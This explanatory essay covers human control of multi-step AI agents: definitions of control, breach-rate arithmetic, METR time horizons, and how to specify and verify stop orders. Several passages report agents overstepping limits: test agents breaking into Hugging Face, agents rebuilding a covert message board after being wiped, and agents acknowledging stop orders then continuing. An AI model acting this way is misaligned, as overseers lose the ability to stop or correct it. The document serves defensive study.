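# What control means for AI systems that act over multi-step tasks

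## What an AI agent is and why long tasks make control harder

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, usually with access to tools such as a web browser or a payment service. The model is now almost always a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the next question after each answer, an agent can work for hours, running programs, sending messages and spending money, while the person who set the task does something else.

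Control roughly means that people can stop an AI agent, overrule it, redirect it and keep it within limits while it is running. Those limits do not always hold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Longer tasks make control harder, partly because of simple arithmetic.

### The agent loop

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent's software first gives the model the request, the user's address, a list of the tools it may use and perhaps some notes from earlier sessions. The model then produces text, part of which is a call to a tool, such as a search for cream cheese on a supermarket's website. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's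 input. The shop has run out, so the model chooses another shop or a substitute. After several more rounds, the agent has filled a basket, booked a delivery slot and paid.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the same cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat. It counts a system as an agent only if it runs this cycle, and it calls the software that turns the model's text into actions the harness. "Plan" here means output that would count as planning if a person had written it, and implies nothing about what goes on inside the model. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one task, and an agent's principal is the person or organisation with authority over it.

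Permissions determine which tool calls the software will carry out. The shopping assistant might be allowed to read the user's calendar but not change it, or to fill a basket but not pay until the user approves. An agent may also hand part of the work to other agents, often called sub-agents. For example, one might compare prices while another looks for a recipe. Each sub-agent runs its own loop. A spending limit that the user gave the first agent reaches the others only if the first agent passes it on or the software enforces it on all of them.

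In the white paper's story, the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead of cream cheese, and the user notices too late for a refund. Shavit and colleagues point out that several parties could have prevented this. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, and the company that built the product on it could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have chosen not to let the assistant buy things. Even the airline could have required a human's consent.

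### Alignment, containment, oversight and control

The plane ticket also helps to separate four words that people often use loosely.

- Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its principals intend. An aligned assistant does not book flights for someone who wants to bake.
- Containment consists of limits on what a system can reach or do, enforced from outside the model. A payment card that works only in grocery shops would have blocked the ticket, whatever the model tried.
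- Oversight means that people or other systems watch and review what the agent does, with or without the power to intervene. A user who reads the purchase log the next morning is exercising oversight, though it does not get the money back.
- Control is the ability to stop, override, redirect and limit the system while it is running. The user has it if she sees the airline's page open, types "stop", and the booking stops.

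A system can have one of these without another. A well-aligned agent with no working stop command is not under control in this sense, and a tightly contained agent might ignore every order it receives and still do little damage. Definitions of control also vary. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, which includes oversight. It notes that different authors use definitions that are not equivalent, and it does not claim that its own are better. "AI control" is also the name of a research programme on how to get useful work safely out of models that may be untrustworthy.

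### What scaling covers

In most writing about AI, "scaling" means using more computation to train a model, which generally makes the model more capable. For control, scaling also includes giving agents longer tasks, running more copies of them at once, and widening their permissions. A company can do all of these without any new training.

Use of AI agents can grow fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's own researchers work with agents, puts the median researcher's daily usage in October 2026 at $2,400 at list prices, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, it was $23,000, up 105%. More expensive models could account for part of the rise, so the dollar figures are an imperfect measure of how much more the agents did.

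Running more copies of an agent adds steps just as longer tasks do, so ten copies each doing a 1,000-step job take 10,000 steps in total. Wider permissions don't add steps, but they increase the damage a bad step can do. They can also remove the pauses at which a person would have checked the agent's work.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent is told not to touch any file outside one folder, and each of its steps stays within this limit with probability 0.999. If the steps are independent, the probability that all *n* of them stay within the limit is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 steps this is about 0.37, so nearly two runs in three contain at least one breach.

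| Probability that one step respects the limit | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

If an agent has a small probability *q* of breaching its limits at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps without a breach is close to e^(−*nq*), where *nq* is the expected number of breaches. An agent that takes on tasks ten times as long must therefore breach its limits a tenth as often per step to have the same chance of finishing without a breach. To keep 99% of 1,000-step runs free of breaches, the breach rate has to be about one in 100,000 steps.

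Real steps are not independent, and the dependence can push the figure either way.

The chance of a clean run goes up if breaches cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the agent never breaches the limit in nine tasks out of ten, and in the tenth it does so at one step in a hundred. The average over all steps is still one in a thousand, but about 90% of 1,000-step runs are clean, compared with 37% when breaches are spread evenly. The other 10% are almost certain to include a breach. Task success does seem to cluster like this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports results for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Breaches of limits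 may not cluster as strongly, but if they do, a thousand clean test runs on tasks where breaches are rare would be little evidence that the agent will stay within its limits on other tasks.

The chance of a clean run falls if the breach rate climbs during the run. There is reason to expect this sometimes, because Reid and colleagues note that language models lose track of the task over longer contexts and that early errors in long-horizon planning compound over later steps. Suppose the breach rate starts at one in a thousand and rises steadily to five in a thousand by step 1,000. The chance of a clean run is then about 5%, but a tester who had measured only the opening steps would predict about 37%.

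A mistake in doing a task can be easier to fix than a breach of a limit. An agent that writes a faulty program at step 300 can repair it at step 310 and still get the right result, but a sent email or a non-refundable ticket is much harder to take back. Even with that room for repair, agents have had trouble with long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that they seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills for single steps.

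These calculations assume that nobody steps in. A person who checked every fiftieth step and could undo any errors would in effect split a long run into short ones. But according to METR, agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so there is less time to notice errors. Reid and colleagues cite a similar finding from the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment backed by over 30 countries, that humans have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail.

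### How long the tasks are now

The best-known measure of task length is METR's 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and generally takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours, as people very often assume.

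In January 2026 METR (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days for models since 2024. By August the newest model on METR's page was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This limit comes from the test suite, in which 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest are estimates.

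METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse on work that required judgment. When models were asked to design new evaluations for AI models, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

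The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

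The larger doubt is whether these results carry over to real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is not true of most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the charts with records from inside AI companies, using the stricter standard of 80% success. At that standard, METR's chart credits Claude Mythos Preview with tasks of about four hours. For the companies' own work, Naam gets roughly nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the second after an adjustment of his own. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured, since an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, but he argues that this doesn't explain all of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard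 for an employee.

Naam makes a good case against reading METR's horizon as a measure of useful work. It is a weaker case for worrying less about control, because an agent that fails at a long task has still acted throughout it, with whatever permissions it had. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. By that estimate, about two thirds of the October attempts were still unsuccessful, and a limit on the agent could have failed during any of them.

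Anyone who has to judge an agent, or a company's promise about one, therefore faces three questions. What has to be true for people to count as in control of the agent? When a company has promised that its systems will not cross some limit, do they stay within it? Does control have to be in place before the company makes its systems more capable or gives them more to do?

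## Choosing a definition of control

Whether people count as being in control of an agent depends partly on how control is defined, and a single case shows how widely the definitions differ.

Suppose a company gives an agent 200 supplier invoices to pay. The main agent checks each invoice and passes the approved ones to a sub-agent, which sends payments to the bank in batches of 12. After 120 payments, the finance manager notices that a supplier's bank details have changed since last month, which can be a sign of fraud, and types "stop". The main agent replies that it has stopped, and it does stop checking invoices. But nobody built a way for the order to reach the sub-agent, so it sends the 12 payments already in its queue, bringing the total to 132.

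### Whether inputs can bring a system to any state

Control engineering has the most exact definition. Engineers describe a system by its state, a list of numbers that determines what it will do next, and by the inputs an operator can give it. The system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs brings it to any other state in finite time. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, an overview of research on the limits of controlling advanced AI, gives a looser definition, in which A controls B if A can influence B so as to reach the states A desires.

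In the simplest models, the state *x* changes from one step to the next according to

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

where *u* is the operator's input, the matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, and B describes where the input enters. If the state consists of *n* numbers, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank *n*, which means that its columns point in *n* independent directions. Whatever the inputs add to the state over *n* steps is a combination of these columns, so *n* independent columns put every state within reach. The test goes back to work by the engineer Rudolf Kalman around 1960.

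A crude model of the invoice agent needs two numbers, the total number of payments sent so far and the number sent per step. At each step the total grows by the rate and the rate stays the same, so A = [[1,1],[0,1]]. The test's result depends on where the manager's input enters.

- If she can change the rate, B = (0,1) and AB = (1,1). The columns are independent, the rank is 2 and the system passes.
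- If she can change only the total, by sending or reversing payments herself, B = (1,0) and AB is also (1,0). The rank is 1 and the system fails. She could hold the total at 120 by reversing 12 payments at every step, but the agent would go on sending them.

The 12 late payments look like a failure of the second kind, since the order had no route to the queue. Yet a system that passes the test could send them too. Suppose the agent has sent 120 payments at a rate of 12 per step, and the manager enters −12. At the next step the rate is zero, but the total is 132, because a batch went out while the order took effect. The test guarantees that she can get back to a total of 120 with the agent at rest. She would enter −24 and then +12, and in between the agent would run at −12 payments per step. The model allows this, but the company would have to recover 12 payments from their recipients, and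 one of them may be a thief.

This definition of controllability therefore doesn't specify how quickly a system stops or what it does before stopping, which are the things a principal most needs to know about an agent whose actions are hard to undo.

A more basic obstacle is that nobody can write down A and B for an agent built on a language model. Its state would have to include the text it is working from and the files and accounts it has changed, plus the same for each sub-agent, so the state would grow whenever it started a new one. It may also respond differently to the word "stop" from one run to the next. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. Fuel injection pumps meet those conditions, and engineers control them without anyone watching. Manheim and Homewood argue that designing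 controls to limit failures becomes impossible where the context changes or the scope of action is unbounded.

A principal would not want an agent whose inputs can bring it to any state, because some of those inputs are web pages and emails written by strangers, who could then steer the agent too.

### Whether the agent yields to an order

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, drop the requirement that every state be reachable. Under their definition, which is close to the working one given earlier, people can reliably halt, override, redirect or constrain a running system with explicit signals. The system must also remain as useful as usual when there is no such signal. Without that condition, an agent that refused to pay any invoice would count as perfectly controllable.

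They set out five requirements, and the invoice agent does badly on them.

- **Authority** means that higher-priority signals win over the task. The main agent met this requirement, since it put the manager's order ahead of the remaining invoices. The sub-agent never received the order.
- **Interruptibility** means that a stop comes in time and that the activity does not continue by another route. Li and colleagues name delegation as one such route, and it is the one the 12 payments took.
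- **Runtime enforceability** means that the system can block a prohibited action, where training would only discourage it. The payment tool went on accepting requests after the order, so nothing was enforcing it.
- **Persistence** means that an order stays in force over many steps and new inputs. The case leaves this open, but an agent that started again when the next invoice arrived would fail.
- **Auditability** means that people can reconstruct from the logs what happened. A log of the main agent alone would show a successful stop at 120 payments.

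By this definition, the company was not in control, even if all 12 invoices turn out to be genuine. The main agent's acknowledgement doesn't change that. Li and colleagues saw similar behavior in their tests, where agents often acknowledged a restriction and then carried on.

Li and colleagues argue that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability concerns whether people keep authority over it when the default is inadequate or in dispute. This is their reply to the objection that the invoice case is only a failure of alignment, because a better-trained sub-agent would have checked for new orders before paying. The case supports their distinction, since both agents did what they had been asked to do and the fault was a missing connection. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation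 Apollo Research, which says that "pure malfunctions" might occur even if someone solved the alignment problem.

Li and colleagues concede that strong control has drawbacks. A badly designed control layer can block harmless actions or ask for human help when it isn't needed, and someone has to decide who may interrupt the agent. Their definition doesn't account for whether the person with that authority is paying attention. If the manager had been at lunch, all 200 payments would have gone out, but the agent would have been equally controllable under this definition.

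### Whether people get what they want

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The outcome must not be certain in advance, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Chin and colleagues find engineering definitions too narrow because they require physical interventions, while a teacher can be in control of a class, or a party in control of a government, without them. They distinguish the entity that sets goals, here the company, from the system it uses to achieve them, here its agents, staff and bank account. An entity needs four things to be in control.

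A controller has to be able to set goals and change them. The manager changed a goal when she replaced "pay the approved invoices" with "pay nothing until I have checked".

It also needs a working control loop of sensing the situation, deciding what to do, intervening, and repeating. The manager's decision was sound, but her sensing and intervention failed. The main agent's reply gave her the impression that payments had ended, and her intervention reached only one of the two agents.

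The third aspect is requisite variety, a term that Chin and colleagues take from the cybernetics pioneer Ashby. It means having enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in the environment. A heating system, for example, needs enough power to cope with a blizzard, and it has to measure the temperature often enough to respond to changes. A single command to stop one process provides little of this capacity when an agent can start sub-agents.

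Finally, the goals of the parts have to align closely enough with the goals of the whole. Emptying the queue served the company's purpose until the manager changed the goal. After that, it worked against her.

On all these counts, the manager was not in control of her new goal. The company may still have been in control of a larger one, because Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to who has it and at what level. Suppose the company wants its suppliers paid and fraudsters kept out, and its bank holds every payment for 24 hours. The next morning the company cancels the one bad payment and lets the rest through. It gets what it wanted without direct control over the sub-agent. Chin and colleagues compare this to a delivery company, which gets parcels delivered by setting its drivers' routes, schedules and bonuses rather than by driving the trucks itself.

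This is how, according to Chin and colleagues, people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a company might cut the staff who understood its accounts because it wrongly assumed that AI could replace them, or fake evidence might overwhelm the courts. Chin and colleagues conclude that loss of control in their sense does not require superintelligence and has been possible for a long time.

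Their weakness is that they leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliably" to whoever sets the goal. If a company can describe its goal afterwards, it can nearly always find one that it achieved. On the day of the 12 payments, for example, it could have said the goal was that no supplier waited too long. To get a usable verdict, the company has to write down the goal, and how reliably it must be met, before the agent starts.

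### Whether the outcome answers to human reasons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and several governments demanded it without a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a human's presence is not enough, since the human's whole task might be to press a button whenever a light goes on. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own.

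The tracking condition requires the system to respond demonstrably to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, however many layers of software lie in between. This means that the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the condition with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because most wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The sub-agent might likewise pay 12 genuine invoices and still fail to track the manager's reasons, because it would have paid them whatever she had found.

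The tracing condition is that people can trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, quotes a fuller wording, in which the system's actions must be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of such a person. That understanding can come earlier than the act. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsibility at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. In the invoice case, one would look for somebody who understood that a stop order did not reach the queue. If an engineer knew this and released the agent anyway, the outcome traces back to her. If nobody knew, the condition fails, leaving what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

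The reasons that count can belong to designers, programmers or legislators, not just the operator. Suppose the engineer deliberately, and with good grounds, let queues run empty because halting a batch halfway could leave payments that the bank had made but the ledger did not show. The 12 payments would then respond to a human reason and trace back to someone who understood them, so the agent could be under meaningful human control even though it ignored the manager.

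Others might say that stopping a fraud was the more relevant reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who share their definition can disagree about this, because deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral judgement. That makes the definition a poor basis for a pass-or-fail test. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* also describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law.

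### Whether a measure prevents harm or finds it afterwards

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight mainly by timing. They define control as operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it is meant to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. Some oversight is preventive, such as an alarm that alerts a person to an anomaly, but such oversight still requires a control that the person can use.

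By this distinction, the company's oversight worked but its control failed, because the manager spotted the changed bank details in time and had no effective way to respond.

The result depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood use the example of an automated production line with human quality inspectors. Management can describe the inspectors as oversight of the line, or describe the line and inspectors together as one system with a control inside it. The stop order worked if the system is the main agent alone, but failed if the system includes both agents. If it also includes a bank that holds payments for 24 hours, the company may have had control. An auditor who reads that an agent "can be stopped at any time" should therefore first ask what counts as the agent.

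The distinction matters legally because the EU AI Act requires human oversight but, according to Manheim and Homewood, does not clearly define it. They warn about arrangements in which a person approves decisions that the process has effectively already made. For example, a clerk who clicked "approve" 200 times would be a human in the loop but would do little to improve the chance of catching the fraud.

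### When control counts as lost

Loss of control usually means that the responsible people can no longer stop or correct a system, but the definitions reviewed by Stix and colleagues differ on how severe and lasting this has to be. The Singapore Consensus and an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report both require that there be no clear path to regaining control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction".

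The 12 payments would be a loss of control under a literal reading of the bill, but not under the Singapore Consensus, because the manager could call the bank and freeze the account. Stix and colleagues looked at other industries and found no agreed definition there either. In aviation, for example, "loss of control" can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone.

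They instead propose degrees, measured by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its economic damage stays below the threshold that US homeland security officials use for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
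- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The invoice case is a deviation, even if all 12 payments went to thieves. This category is useful because Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead to false alarms and make people sceptical of the real danger. The evidence for the two axes, severity and persistence, is weaker. Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on them, but used economic impact as a stand-in for both, on scales they describe as arbitrary. Their chart therefore gives little information about cases where severity and persistence differ, such as a program that steals small sums and that nobody can shut down.

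How much harm a failure does also depends on where the agent works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three factors: how critical the systems it deals with are, its access to channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions. Stix and colleagues use a very similar list. A stop order that misses a sub-agent is a nuisance at a florist's but could be far worse at a clearing house that settles trades between banks, even if the agent behaves the same way in both. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires. If the invoice company had let the sub-agent send only one payment at a time, with fresh approval for each, at most one would have gone out after the stop order.

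### Whether more control is always better

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom, whereas most of this literature treats control as something people should want more of. Self-control is widely seen as good in itself, but control over another person is usually bad in itself. If an AI system were a person, or merely represented one, as a humanlike robot might, full control over it would be morally troubling and a lack of control would be unsafe. Nyholm calls this a control dilemma. He doubts that robots will become persons, and his main concern is what owning a fully obedient humanlike machine would symbolise.

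According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. Employers, teachers and heads of research teams have considerable control over other people within the bounds of a role, and few would call that wrong in itself. The dilemma looks much less severe if nobody needs total control.

The objection hardly arises for the invoice agent. Nyholm says that control over pure tools is typically good, and he suggests that an organisation that controls its AI systems could be exercising a kind of self-control. The objection would become serious if there were strong reasons to think that an AI system was a person.

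Obedience can also be unsafe. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order might stop suddenly on a motorway and cause a crash. Similarly, a payment agent that obeyed an order to stop after sending money but before recording the payment could lead the company to pay the same invoice twice.

### Matching the definition to the decision

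Davidovic (2023) argues in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that people who call for meaningful human control often don't state its purpose, and that different purposes need different institutions. The same goes for control in general. An engineer, an auditor and a court have different decisions to make about the same 12 payments.

| Decision | Definition that suits it | What to find out about the invoice agent |
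|---|---|---|
| How to build a payment queue or spending limit | Control engineering | Whether a stop input reaches the queue, and how many payments leave first |
| Whether to let an agent pay invoices unattended | Runtime authority | Whether a stop order ends all payments, including those by sub-agents |
| Whether a company can depend on agents for its accounts | Setting and getting goals | Whether the right people still get their money when an agent goes wrong |
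| Who answers for a bad payment | Meaningful human control | Who understood that the queue would outlast a stop order |
| Whether a safeguard prevents harm or only reveals it | Control as distinct from oversight | Which measures could act before the money left |
| How large a response an incident needs | Degrees of loss of control | How much damage it did, and how hard it was to interrupt |

The table includes a control-engineering row because a queue or a spending counter is simple enough to model, even when the agent that uses it is not.

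Mistakes are likely when people use evidence of control under one definition to support a claim that relies on another. A company might promise that people can always stop its payment agents, and point to records showing that staff reviewed every run. Those records are evidence of oversight, but the promise is about runtime authority. To check it, someone would have to order stops at awkward moments and count the payments that went out afterwards. The tester and the company would first need to agree on whether a payment already in the queue when the stop was ordered counts as a breach.

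## Specifying control for a sequence of actions

The promise "We can stop the payment agent at any time" can't be checked against logs because it doesn't specify what has to stop or how soon. To test it, the company needs a requirement that each trajectory either meets or fails. For the invoice agent, the requirement could be as follows, with five seconds as an example delay:

| Clause | Requirement | What failure looks like |
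|---|---|---|
| Who may give the order | Anyone in the finance team may order a stop from the payments console. Only the manager or her deputy may lift it. | A supplier's email tells the agent to resume, and it does |
| What may continue | No payments. The agent may finish a ledger entry it has begun, and report. | The agent pays "the last few" to complete a batch |
| Delay | No payment takes effect more than 5 seconds after the order | Most stops take one second, but this one takes nine |
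| Reach | The order binds every sub-agent and queue working on the task | The main agent stops, and the sub-agent sends its 12 queued payments |
| Persistence | The order holds through later steps, new inputs and restarts | The agent starts again when the next invoice arrives |
| Proof | The bank's log shows no later payment | The only evidence is the agent's message that it has stopped |
| Reversal | The company knows which payments it can recall, and for how long | The time for a recall runs out before anyone checks what left |

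A single check covers the clauses on delay, reach and persistence. Let *s* be the time of the order, *D* the permitted delay, and *r* the time when someone with authority lifts the order. The run passes if no payment from the task takes effect between *s* + *D* and *r*. A queued payment is therefore a breach if it goes out after the permitted five seconds.

We also need to define when an action "takes effect." *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) uses the commit point, after which a tool can no longer revoke the action by itself. For a payment, this is the request that captures the money, and preparation before it doesn't count.

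### Who may give the order and what it forbids

An agent reads text from many people who have no authority over it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to limit what agents may do, therefore distinguishes information that may inform a decision from sources that may approve one. For example, an agent can look up where to send a payment in a supplier directory, but the directory can't authorise the payment.

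Orders to stop raise the same problem. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard halt notice, a line of text that a server adds to whatever the agent is reading. The paper acknowledges that a malicious server could use such notices to manipulate agents. The table lets more people stop the agent than restart it because a false order to stop wastes time, whereas a false order to resume could send money to a thief.

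Munirathinam's notice is a useful model for what an order to stop should forbid. The agent must issue no further commands, tool calls or sub-tasks, and may not treat unfinished work as a reason to continue. The only exception is the smallest step that leaves things in a safe state, after which the agent should report. This exception covers a payment that the bank has made but the ledger doesn't yet show. It must be defined narrowly, or an agent could use it to finish the whole batch.

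Good wording alone did little in Munirathinam's tests. Two older OpenAI models stopped in none of 40 runs, although they acknowledged the order to stop in all 20 runs where it arrived as a message in the conversation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20. When the software around the model ended the loop as soon as the notice appeared, all 120 runs stopped, which this design guarantees. The requirement should therefore apply to the whole system, including that software, not just the model.

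### Sub-agents, queues and later steps

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop and supplies controls such as "pause for approval" and "cancel". Khan tested six frameworks and found that each broke at least one of four requirements: nothing that needs approval happens during a pause, a rejected action never happens, resuming doesn't repeat an action, and nothing takes effect after a cancellation or timeout.

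Five of the six frameworks could ask for approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only the branch that asked. If an agent asked for approval in one branch and issued a refund in another during the same step, the refund went out during the pause, and a later rejection did not undo it. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions scheduled alongside a pause went ahead. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. It happened in 215 of 1,200 runs that Khan set up with live models, but on a more natural set of customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time, which avoids the problem.

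An order may also have to remain in force after the run in which someone gave it. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had turned a shared software repository into a message board. After the experiments were halted and the repository wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days.

Even within one run, an order that exists only in the model's input can disappear when the software shortens that input to make room. It's safer to store the order outside the model and check it before each payment.

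An approval should lapse once the facts behind it change, unlike a stop order, which should last until someone lifts it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delayed action can run after its approval is no longer valid, for example because a contact has changed in the meantime. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff.

### What proves that the stop took effect

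*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown that appears successful but may not stop every action. The operator's software receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's access token and detects that the agent's process has exited. But a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message, and a remote worker can still act on it.

All three signs were real, but each proved less than it seemed to. The confirmation showed that one part of the system had accepted the request. Revoking the token didn't affect other credentials derived from it or work already under way. The exit showed only that one process had ended.

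Zhu and Wang therefore require every place where an action could still take effect to block it and report back. They allow three verdicts: the stop is complete, it is incomplete, or the evidence is inconclusive. No length of silence counts as proof of a stop. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an op-ed about military systems, takes the same view of missing records and argues that an agent should have fewer permissions while they are missing. It adds that the records must come from systems the agent can't alter.

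*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for agent software, has a good list of what to record: when the order came, how long it took to spread, which actions finished first and what exposure remains. If the order takes longer to spread than the declared limit, people have to treat the delay as an incident.

### Harmless steps that break a limit together

Suppose the company requires a second signature before anyone pays a new supplier more than $10,000 in a day. Two sub-agents each pay the supplier $6,000 on the same day, for different invoices. A reviewer who checks each payment separately would approve both, because each is under $10,000. But the trajectory as a whole breaks the rule, because it pays the supplier $12,000 without a second signature.

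Software can enforce this limit during the run by keeping a running total and refusing any payment that would take it over $10,000. But the sub-agents have to share the total and take turns, because if both read "$0 so far" at the same moment, both payments go out. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps this kind of history, and its guarantee also depends on making decisions one at a time.

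Other harmful combinations of actions can't be caught by tracking a total. One sub-agent might look up a supplier's bank details, another put them in a summary, and a third email the summary to an outsider. Reid and colleagues describe harms like this, in which many individually reasonable actions interact and no single step is decisive. To catch the leak in this example, the software has to track where the data came from, since permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it.

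No step of a run can show that the system has failed a requirement such as "enter every payment in the ledger", because it might still enter a missing payment later. Adding a deadline, such as 60 seconds after the payment, makes the requirement testable.

### How much happens before a stop takes effect

Suppose, for illustration, that the invoice agent takes one action every 2 seconds, counting lookups and ledger entries as well as payments. The manager needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and 240 seconds to decide what to do, and her order takes 10 seconds to reach every sub-agent. The agent takes 140 further actions in those 280 seconds.

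Suppose also that 1 action in 200 is hard to reverse, such as an instant payment to a new account. If such actions occur independently, the chance that the agent takes at least one before it stops is 1 − 0.995¹⁴⁰, or about 50%.

| Change | Total delay | Further actions | Chance of at least one hard-to-reverse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 s | 140 | 50% |
| The order reaches every sub-agent at once | 270 s | 135 | 49% |
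| The manager notices at once | 250 s | 125 | 47% |
| The manager decides in half the time | 160 s | 80 | 33% |
| The agent pauses while the manager decides | 40 s | 20 | 10% |

Delivering the order faster hardly helps, because the decision takes most of the time. The manager's best option is to pause the agent as soon as she notices a problem and investigate afterwards. If the problem turns out to be a false alarm, the agent loses about four minutes of work.

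Control commands still need a tested maximum delivery time, because delivery can sometimes be much slower than usual. In Zhan and colleagues' pilot runs, 99% of commands arrived within about a third of a second. In the main runs, the 99th percentile for the busiest site was as high as 2.3 seconds. Eurasia Review warns against relying on an average because it would hide these late arrivals.

The company could instead require approval only for hard-to-reverse actions. The agent could then not take any of these actions before the manager decided, however slow she was, as long as the software recognised them all and the approval step worked. The agent would request approval about once every 400 seconds of work. If it waited 240 seconds for each answer, it would spend 37.5% of its time waiting. Requiring approval for every action would produce 200 times as many requests, nearly all for harmless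 steps.

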